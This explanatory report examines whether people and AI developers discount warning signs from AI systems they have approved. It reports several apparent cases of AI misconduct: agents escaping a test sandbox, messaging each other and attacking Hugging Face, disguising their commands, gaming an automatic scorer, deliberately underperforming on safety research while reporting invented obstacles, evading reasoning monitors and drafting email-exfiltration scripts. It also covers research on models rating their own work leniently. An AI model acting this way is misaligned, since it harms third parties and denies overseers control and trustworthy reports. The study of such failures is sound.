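Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from evidence that the labels were wrong, but each physician saw limited evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. With groups that small, the observed recovery rates would differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six, even if the true rates were equal. A physician who began with some trust in the labels could reasonably have kept some of that trust.

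The belief that a useless drug worked is harder to excuse. In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered, and physicians rated the drug at nearly 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered and ignored the patients who recovered without the drug, which is the omission Nickerson describes.

The experiments had no group whose labels came from a human, so they can't show that physicians trusted the AI more than they would have trusted a colleague. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found a similar result among members of the public, using labels they had not explicitly attributed to an AI. Both results may be due to trust in labels of any kind.

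### When a reliable system gets worse

A reviewer who has vouched for a model has usually seen it work well before she sees it make mistakes. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial with a similar sequence, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers cut the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, then to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

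A moderate decline is hard to spot if the user is often wrong herself. Suppose a physician chooses between two diagnoses and is right 75% of the time on her own. If an AI is right 90% of the time, she will disagree with it in 30% of cases. If its accuracy falls to 60%, she will disagree with it in 45% of cases. Each disagreement is only 1.5 times as likely with the worse system, and the mistake may well be hers. If the AI is always wrong, however, they will disagree in 75% of cases. Five disagreements in a row would be nearly 100 times as likely with that system as with the original one, so it is surprising that so few physicians noticed the final collapse.

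In the last stage, physicians who had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did worse than those who saw the AI's answer first, at 52% compared with 65%. This counts against the idea that physicians went wrong mainly because the AI's answer shaped their first impression. But the last stage also paired sounds with pictures that didn't match them, which would confuse anyone, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The trial had no comparison group that met the AI only after it had got worse, so nobody can tell how much of the physicians' trust came from the system's good start and how much they would have given to any machine.

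Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a similar pattern in his own research. People came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at spotting even obvious errors. Because the reliance came from use, people could develop it with a system someone else had chosen.

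Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI also erodes the skills that overseers need. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draws on earlier research into automation. If they are right, an evaluator who vouches for a model and then leaves her own work to it will become less able to recognise an anomaly, even if she has no wish to defend her judgement.

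People can catch fewer of an AI's errors without making more errors overall. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. People with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* that when the AI was wrong, participants were right 36.7% of the time on their own and 20.6% of the time with its help. Their overall accuracy changed little (62.5% alone, 61.7% with one assistant and 64.5% with another) because the AI helped them on the cases it got right.

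Someone who copied a highly accurate AI every time would catch none of its errors and still outperform most people who tried to catch them. So a low catch rate does not prove that people discount the AI's errors. It matters more for someone like a safety reviewer, whose job is to stop the AI's rare but serious errors, because she adds nothing if she agrees with the AI whenever it is wrong.

### Approving an agent's actions

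AI agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and records of their use can show whether people check them less with experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asks for permission before each action by default, but users can let it approve its own actions. New users allowed this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, gives a figure of over 40% for users with 750 or more sessions.

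According to the summary, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But users who no longer approve actions beforehand can stop one only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if these users were paying less attention overall.

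Anthropic saw the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but also warned that some users may simply have changed the default settings to suit themselves (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier). People who stopped trusting the agent would also have been less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the remaining users would look more trusting even if no individual's trust had grown.

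Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who keep the permission prompts approve 97% of those for individual actions, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Careful users would also approve nearly all the actions if nearly all were harmless. To test how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

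Anyone who read the command would have seen that it was dangerous. Fifty harmless prompts make it reasonable to expect another, but not to approve a command that is visibly dangerous. Most of the testers who approved it had probably stopped reading, so they missed the danger rather than discounting it. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

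The settings that users choose are closer to endorsement. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets the agent run certain kinds of command without asking. Such a rule records the user's judgement that those commands are safe. It also means that she won't be prompted when one of them is dangerous, so her endorsement keeps her from seeing the anomaly.

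People who check an agent's work often check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed people overseeing agents on programming tasks with hidden defects, such as faulty refund logic. In the first round, participants carried out extra checks in 92% of cases, but those checks produced evidence of the defect in only 42%. Over both rounds, participants resolved the defect in 26 of 71 cases. In 36 of the other 45, they never produced evidence of the defect. In five they produced evidence but didn't see what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't fix it.

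Only the five cases in which people misunderstood the evidence could involve discounting. Participants found the defect more often in the second round (57%). They were no more likely to run extra checks, but the checks they ran were better aimed.

### When people give up on algorithms too soon

Other experiments have found that people abandon machines too readily. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) summarises this research as showing that people lose confidence more quickly in an AI system than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistakes, and that some refuse to use an algorithm that is better than the alternative.

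Judging a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake can be reasonable. A human forecaster may have been tired that day, but a program that gets a case wrong will often get every similar case wrong, so one mistake is stronger evidence of how it will perform in future. This doesn't justify choosing a human forecaster whose overall record is worse than the program's.

Later results have been inconsistent. *Knowing About Knowing* also describes algorithm appreciation, the opposite tendency, and notes that the way researchers present the human and the algorithm affects how competent each seems. Two experiments may reach opposite conclusions about the same algorithm if one compares it with an expert and the other with an ordinary person.

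The timing of mistakes also matters. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites two experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical, so they later relied on it too little. Spatola found that earlier reliance made people miss later mistakes. Both results fit Rabin and Schrag's model, in which people interpret new evidence in light of their first impression. A reviewer who vouches for an AI model has normally formed a good first impression of it, so she is more likely to make the error Spatola describes.

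People may also need to see mistakes clearly before they lose trust. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm err, but the physicians who treated fictitious patients never saw a clear mistake, because no single recovery could prove a label wrong. An evaluator may stop trusting a model that once makes up an obviously false claim, but keep trusting one that gets a fifth of its tax calculations slightly wrong.

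Experts sometimes give an AI too little weight without having seen it fail. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which can lead to giving them too much weight. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds that a patient has a disease, reads a scan and raises the odds to 4 to 1. The AI also arrives at 4 to 1, using the same features of the scan. She should stay at about 4 to 1, but if she treats the two readings as independent, she will go to 16 to 1. The same person can therefore underrate an AI that disagrees with her and still give too much weight to its agreement.

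### Who approved the model?

In these experiments, researchers varied the label on a grade, the quality of an AI's advice or the help people had in checking it. None randomly assigned who chose or approved the AI, so their results can show automation bias, confirmation bias or failure to look, but not an effect of endorsing the AI.

The finding on algorithm aversion closest to this question is that people became willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its advice, according to *Knowing About Knowing*. They may have felt that the result was partly theirs, which would resemble the effect of vouching. Or they may have expected their changes to improve the forecasts, which would not involve any attachment to the algorithm.

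A direct test could use the design suggested for the students who promoted a store manager, replacing the candidates with two coding models. All participants would see the same anomalies in their preferred model and estimate the chance that it was unsound. If those who had approved the model themselves gave a lower estimate on average, that would be an endorsement effect.

Researchers could run this test more cleanly with a model than with a person. They could plant a flaw in one copy and not in another, so they would know which anomalies deserved concern, and they could show every participant the same behaviour. Promoting the store manager had an effect of about 0.31 standard deviations on the promotion ratings. If vouching for a model had an equally large effect, researchers would need roughly 330 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic hired more than three times that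 many testers to see who would approve a dangerous command.

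## Have AI developers discounted warning signs in their own models?

An AI developer vouches for a model by releasing it, and for a containment environment by running a dangerous test in it. Its staff are usually the first to see evidence that either judgement was wrong. Participants in the experiments on overseers never approved an AI, but developers do so every few months. However, the companies write most of the accounts of what happened next, and they seldom include what individual employees thought.

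### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before release, automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no test for it among its release checks. It released the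 update because users liked it. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the "biggest miss" was giving the automated tests and A/B tests more weight than the staff's concerns.

The users' approval was weak evidence on this question, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. Suppose users prefer 70% of sound updates and 80% of sycophantic ones to the old version. A favourable A/B test is then slight evidence of sycophancy, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If testers feel uneasy about 10% of sound updates and 40% of sycophantic ones, their unease is stronger evidence of sycophancy, with a ratio of 4. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so the training had pushed the model towards a good test result whether or not it improved the model.

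OpenAI gave the testers' unease too little weight, but it did so before it had endorsed the update. The people who built the update may already have been attached to it, but an evaluator with no earlier involvement could easily have made the same decision from the same test results.

After the release, OpenAI watched user feedback and its own data for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving acceptably. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Because that version was ready, OpenAI could withdraw its endorsement fairly easily.

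OpenAI now thinks the testers were "hinting at something important". Whether it should have listened at the time depends on how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI does not report. If they had also been uneasy about half of all good updates, ignoring them would usually have been right.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

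The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They could fetch software from an internal server called Artifactory, and they found ways to leave each other messages on it and to reach the internet through it. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had mainly vouched for the sandbox. Running a hacking test with safeguards off makes sense only if someone has judged that the sandbox will contain the model. OpenAI hadn't vouched for the research model in a comparable way, since it never meant to release it.

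Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains examples of both signs the company missed and signs it noticed but didn't act on.

| Date | Sign | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | An internal team | OpenAI does not say |
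| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Someone had taken control of Artifactory | Incident responders | Shut it down, rebuilt it and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing until 19 July |

#### The alert on 27 June

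The alert on 27 June is the warning sign most likely to have been discounted. By itself it was weak evidence of a faulty sandbox, since a model taking a hacking test might well scan a network. But staff traced the alert and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. Agents in a sound sandbox should rarely be able to do either.

Suppose hacking tests set off a scanning alert half the time in a sound sandbox and three-quarters of the time in a leaky one. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of a leak. Suppose also that agents set up a message board in 1 of every 1,000 tests in a sound sandbox and 1 of every 20 in a leaky one. Finding a message board then has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of a leak.

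The staff had therefore seen strong evidence that the sandbox was not secure, but they let the test continue. They may have settled on a benign explanation, that agents in a hacking test were bound to do some hacking. Or they may have accepted that the sandbox was leaking but expected any damage to stay on OpenAI's own network. In that case they interpreted the anomaly correctly but misjudged the risk of continuing.

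OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that it contains essentially no reasoning from employees. The report also doesn't link the on-call staff to the decision to trust the sandbox. People on call often deal with systems that others have built and approved, so these staff may have been more like fresh evaluators than like ones who had vouched for the sandbox.

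#### The repair on 5 July

By 5 July, staff had come across the message board twice. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know the board existed or understand why its messages mattered, so they could not have discounted it as a warning. SOE's Dutch section may likewise have been unaware of Leo Marks's suspicions when he reported them to his superior.

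The leaders took seriously what they did know about. The responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used. The next day OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw.

In Chinn and Brewer's terms, this was a peripheral change. OpenAI stopped trusting one server's configuration but still trusted the sandbox. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it again less than two days later.

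Blaming Artifactory was reasonable, because the agents had found their earlier ways out through it too. But if the software was the problem, putting it back into service was risky. Someone who knew that agents had escaped through a different flaw in May would have had more reason to expect another flaw. The responders may not have known this, and a fresh evaluator without that knowledge might have made the same repair. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment completely.

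#### The signs that nobody read

OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI had systems that checked models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents and much less on research tests. Some of the attacking agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised, but nobody had read those remarks, so OpenAI had not discounted them.

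OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after studying the attack closely, so the estimate is more relevant to a repeat of it than to a new kind of attack.

Warning signs had also gone unread during training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which made it more likely to do something similar again. When OpenAI reviewed the records after the attack, it found this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on.

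An automatic grader can make this kind of cheating look like progress. If honest work matches the original 60% of the time and copied work always matches, a model that copies is about 1.7 times as likely to produce a match as one that does the work honestly. Anyone who took rising scores as a sign that the model was improving would have mistaken some of its cheating for improvement. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone read the scores this way.

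#### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attackers had reached any of its data. On 19 July OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity on its own network. A day later its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

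OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Once OpenAI's investigators had the evidence, they seem to have accepted it within about a day, which would be surprising if they had strongly wanted to defend the sandbox. But they couldn't have denied it for long, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's server.

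### What OpenAI and outsiders made of the attack

Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the attack at OpenAI's request. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and METR took no payment (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents had done and written.

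They are the closest the case has to fresh evaluators, but they didn't examine the decisions that matter most here, because their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so.

Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI on some points. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer, so this may be mostly a difference of emphasis.

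The disagreement about the records is harder to explain. OpenAI says it saw agents try to falsify the record of their actions, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors see. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. The two statements may refer to different logs. If they refer to the same logs, a transcript that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour than OpenAI's account implies.

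#### Was it a freak event?

OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events were impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. If these really were unlikely to occur together, OpenAI could learn less from the attack about how its models will behave in future.

None of the three was rare on its own, however. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

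The scale of the testing also made a coincidence more likely. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one would do so is 86%. One agent was enough because others could find the board and join, and about 1,200 eventually did.

An organisation can describe an event as a fluke and still respond as if it were likely to happen again. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI wrongly sees the problem as mostly prosaic, but the company's response doesn't suggest complacency. Its shorter account calls the attack a "warning shot", and it gave up the research model and delayed other training.

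GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer test of whether OpenAI defended an endorsement, because the company sells it as a product. Agents using it had joined the attack. OpenAI's benign explanation is that these agents ran without the safeguards in its customers' versions. OpenAI checked this explanation by giving models a similar test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, and found that their tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

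The experiments support the explanation better than assertion alone would, but OpenAI ran them itself and described similar ones using its coding software as preliminary. A hundredfold drop can also leave many failures. If models broke into systems in one test in ten without the safeguards, they would still break in once per 1,000 tests with them, or 1,000 times in a million. Ordinary jobs should cause far fewer break-ins, since most customers don't give their agents impossible hacking tasks.

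#### What the lawsuit may add

OpenAI was writing under legal pressure. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that week and that other states had told it to preserve documents. A company in that position is safer reporting that its leaders didn't know about a message board than that they knew and carried on. But OpenAI also disclosed the decision of 27 June, which makes it look worse.

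California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knew of possible threats but did not isolate its experimental systems well enough, according to Inc. Russia. The suit mentions at least 80 incidents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that all large AI developers face such risks.

Even if the allegation is true, OpenAI may have judged the threats correctly and accepted them. The case could still be useful if it reveals internal messages from 27 June, which would be better evidence of what the on-call staff believed than anything OpenAI has published.

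### Anthropic's breaches, April to July 2026

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, in incidents dating back to April. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta reported such breaches in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

The breach went unreported for three months, which is a long time, but the delay alone isn't evidence of discounting. Anthropic's staff may not have examined the April records until July, which would be a failure to look rather than discounting. But if someone examined the records in April and decided that they showed only a faulty test, that person may have discounted an anomaly.

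A misconfigured test also explains only how a model could reach a real organisation's computers, not why it attacked them. If the model thought they were part of the exercise, it was doing what Anthropic had asked, but if it recognised them as real and carried on, that would be much stronger evidence of a fault in the model itself.

### When developers acted on the signs

OpenAI has also followed up anomalies that would have been easy to explain away. In one case, its researchers noticed that on safety research tasks, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. According to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the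 automatic monitors did not flag a problem.

Each of these sessions could easily be excused, since research is difficult and models often fail at it. The researchers therefore gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and 16% on the others. The tasks were otherwise alike, so difficulty couldn't easily explain the gap.

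Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, suggested that Astra might find the safety tasks dubious but avoid refusing them openly. He said the team had no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. When they added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, which fits his explanation but doesn't prove it. He also pointed out that the behaviour could slow safety research whatever its cause.

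The researchers had a fairly benign explanation but published the result anyway, which is close to the opposite of discounting it. But they may not have been the people who approved Astra, and if they noticed the problem before its release, there was no endorsement to defend.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew a model designed for long tasks from internal use after incidents. The company had endorsed the model by letting staff use it, so its change of mind counts against a general tendency among developers to discount warning signs.

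In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. As with GPT-4o, the warning came before release, but this time OpenAI acted on it. By then OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face attack, much as SOE's staff learned from the Englandspiel and read their agents' later warnings correctly.

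A weaker example is Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk, the risk that a model will pursue aims its developer didn't intend. The company rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 but "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. Because the ratings are for different models, the second doesn't correct the first, as raising the rating for Opus 5 would have. A company could judge every new model honestly and still never reconsider one it had already approved.

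#### Reports since the attack

OpenAI has continued to publish reports of its agents' misbehaviour. In September it released the first six under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 18 November it reported that an agent had written, but not run, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to someone unauthorised. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying that the behaviour might come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, though OpenAI said it was uncertain. It could test this explanation by omitting that training from a model and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

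A developer can also disclose an anomaly and release the model anyway. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews OpenAI's safety report on two later models. Both performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles from their own reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

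OpenAI could have taken these findings fully into account and still judged its safeguards good enough. But the findings make the similar test results less reassuring, since a model that recognises more of its tests may misbehave in fewer of them without behaving any better elsewhere.

The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is still searching its old records, about 50 petabytes of data, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If nobody had examined these records before the Hugging Face attack, most of the incidents were missed rather than discounted. If an employee had already seen any of them, OpenAI would need to find out who, what they concluded, and whether they had approved the system involved.

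## Do AI models go easy on work they have produced or endorsed?

AI agents produce more work than people can read, so developers also use models to check it. Often the same model does the work and checks it. A coding agent may review its own change to a program before anyone accepts it, or an assistant may assess whether an action it has just proposed is safe. If the reviewer at the software firm relied on such checks, she would need to know whether the model reviews its own code as strictly as someone else's.

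Models are also unusually good subjects for studying this question. A person can't forget that she approved something, so researchers have to compare her with somebody else, who may differ from her in other ways. They can show a model the same evidence in a new conversation, without any sign of its earlier involvement, so that the fresh evaluator is the same system with the same knowledge.

### The same patch in two places

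Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, made this comparison with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one test, a model read a bug report from a real software project and wrote a patch, a change to the code that was meant to fix the bug. The project's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The model also rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, in one of three arrangements:

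- In a new conversation, the patch appeared in the user's message.
- In the same turn, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.
- In a later turn, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues tested for self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

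The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, but fell to 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in a later turn. These drops could let many more bad patches through. Suppose the ratings of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, and the model rejects patches below a cut-off that excludes 5% of good ones. It would catch 95% of bad patches with an AUROC of 0.99, 63% with 0.92 and 54% with 0.89.

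The bias mostly raised the ratings of patches that didn't work, perhaps partly because good patches already had high ratings and little room to rise. But leniency does the most harm with bad patches, since a reviewer's job is to catch them.

Khullar and colleagues found the same tendency in judgements of safety. They planted comments encouraging insecure programming in some code, kept the patches that followed this advice, and asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, the bias made approval five times as likely. In a simulation of office work, one model sometimes rated the risk of its disclosure of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Ratings vary between runs, so some large reversals would happen by chance, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

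The tasks were short and simple, and Khullar and colleagues could study only a few cases where a model did something seriously harmful without being steered into it. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5, date from August 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

### What triggers the leniency

Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to how it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in new conversations and told them that they had written the patches, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions were typically within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale.

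When another model had written the patch, the bias was usually much weaker or absent, even if the patch appeared in the evaluating model's own part of the conversation. The bias was strongest when the evaluating model had written the patch and the conversation presented it as that model's work.

Khullar and colleagues don't know how models recognise their own answers, but infer that they do. They cite earlier research suggesting that models favour text they find predictable, which includes most of what they write. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because a model's patch is just as familiar in a user's message, where the model judges it more strictly. Models may also favour their own work to stay consistent, since developers train them to act as coherent agents, but the experiments don't test this directly.

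Ordinary tests can miss the bias because it appears only when both conditions are met. Developers often test how well a model reviews code on a fixed set of patches written by people or other models. In the test on correctness, the AUROC for another model's patches was 0.99 even when they appeared in the reviewing model's own turn. A developer who saw that result might choose a cut-off that works well for other systems' code, then use the model to review its own code.

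According to one chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as another model's work. If the AUROC figures come from the same comparison, some of the gap between 0.89 and 0.99 could reflect a difference between the two judges. Khullar and colleagues also had many models rate one another's patches, and the inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model judged its own patches. That result is stronger evidence that the bias depends on whether the judge wrote the patch.

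Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of its own code, and found no consistent change in its bias toward that code. More reasoning should have reduced the bias if the model had merely been careless. Reviewing the code in a new conversation reduced the bias much more, which makes it an obvious remedy when a model has to review its own work.

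However, models don't go easy on everything attributed to them. In a smaller test, ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written. Seven were harsher on average when the conversation presented the essays as their own, by as much as 2.4 points for Google's Gemma 3. The paper's text describes lenient shifts as more common in this test, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

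### Judges that prefer their own answers

Developers also use models to compare two answers and choose the better one. Several studies have found that a model acting as judge tends to choose its own answer, which is called self-preference. Self-preference differs from self-attribution bias because the two answers are different texts, and the judge's own answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to allow for this by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' true quality.

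A judge model that got a question wrong may also be bad at telling which of two answers to it is right, so it may choose its own worse answer without favouring its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly, or less well than a rival model, replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also lost to the rival, and asked the judge to choose again. They counted the judge's preference for its own bad answers as self-preference only to the extent that it exceeded its preference for the third model's.

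On a set of maths problems, Gemma 2 27B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 42.7% and other models' wrong answers about 41.3%, so it showed little sign of favouring its own work. On general-knowledge questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and other models' wrong answers about 42.7%. That 19-point gap shows a preference for its own work, though it comes from only 50 questions.

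Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced were no longer statistically significant. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in the Qwen models.

These results suggest that most of what researchers had taken for favouritism was poor judgement. They don't undermine the main finding of Khullar and colleagues, who had a model rate the same patch in two different places. A model that was simply bad at judging code would have been bad at it in both.

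Using a second model as judge may not entirely remove the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured answers from models in their own family, such as another version from the same developer, or from models that behave similarly. A model closely related to the one that wrote a patch may therefore not be a fully independent evaluator.

### Defending a first answer

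The models discussed so far judged work without receiving any new evidence against it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when someone disagrees. The researchers gave a model the name of a city and asked which of two latitudes was correct. They then passed on advice from a fictional second model, along with its supposed accuracy, and let the first model answer again. The first model could see its original answer in half of the conversations, while in the rest the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

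Gemma 3 12B, the study's main model, changed its initial answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When a second model disagreed with the initial answer, those rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%.

A model that can't see its first answer may give a different one simply because its answers vary, so some of the changes when the answer was hidden were not changes of mind. The model's confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two options, is better evidence. When both its first answer and the second model's answer were hidden, the model had no new information, and its confidence was almost exactly right. When it could see only its own first answer, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high. To justify a rise from 75% to 96%, it would have needed new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of its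 answer.

The same model also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. For example, if a model is 75% confident and a source that is right 70% of the time gives the opposite answer, the model's confidence should fall to 56%. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to about 27%.

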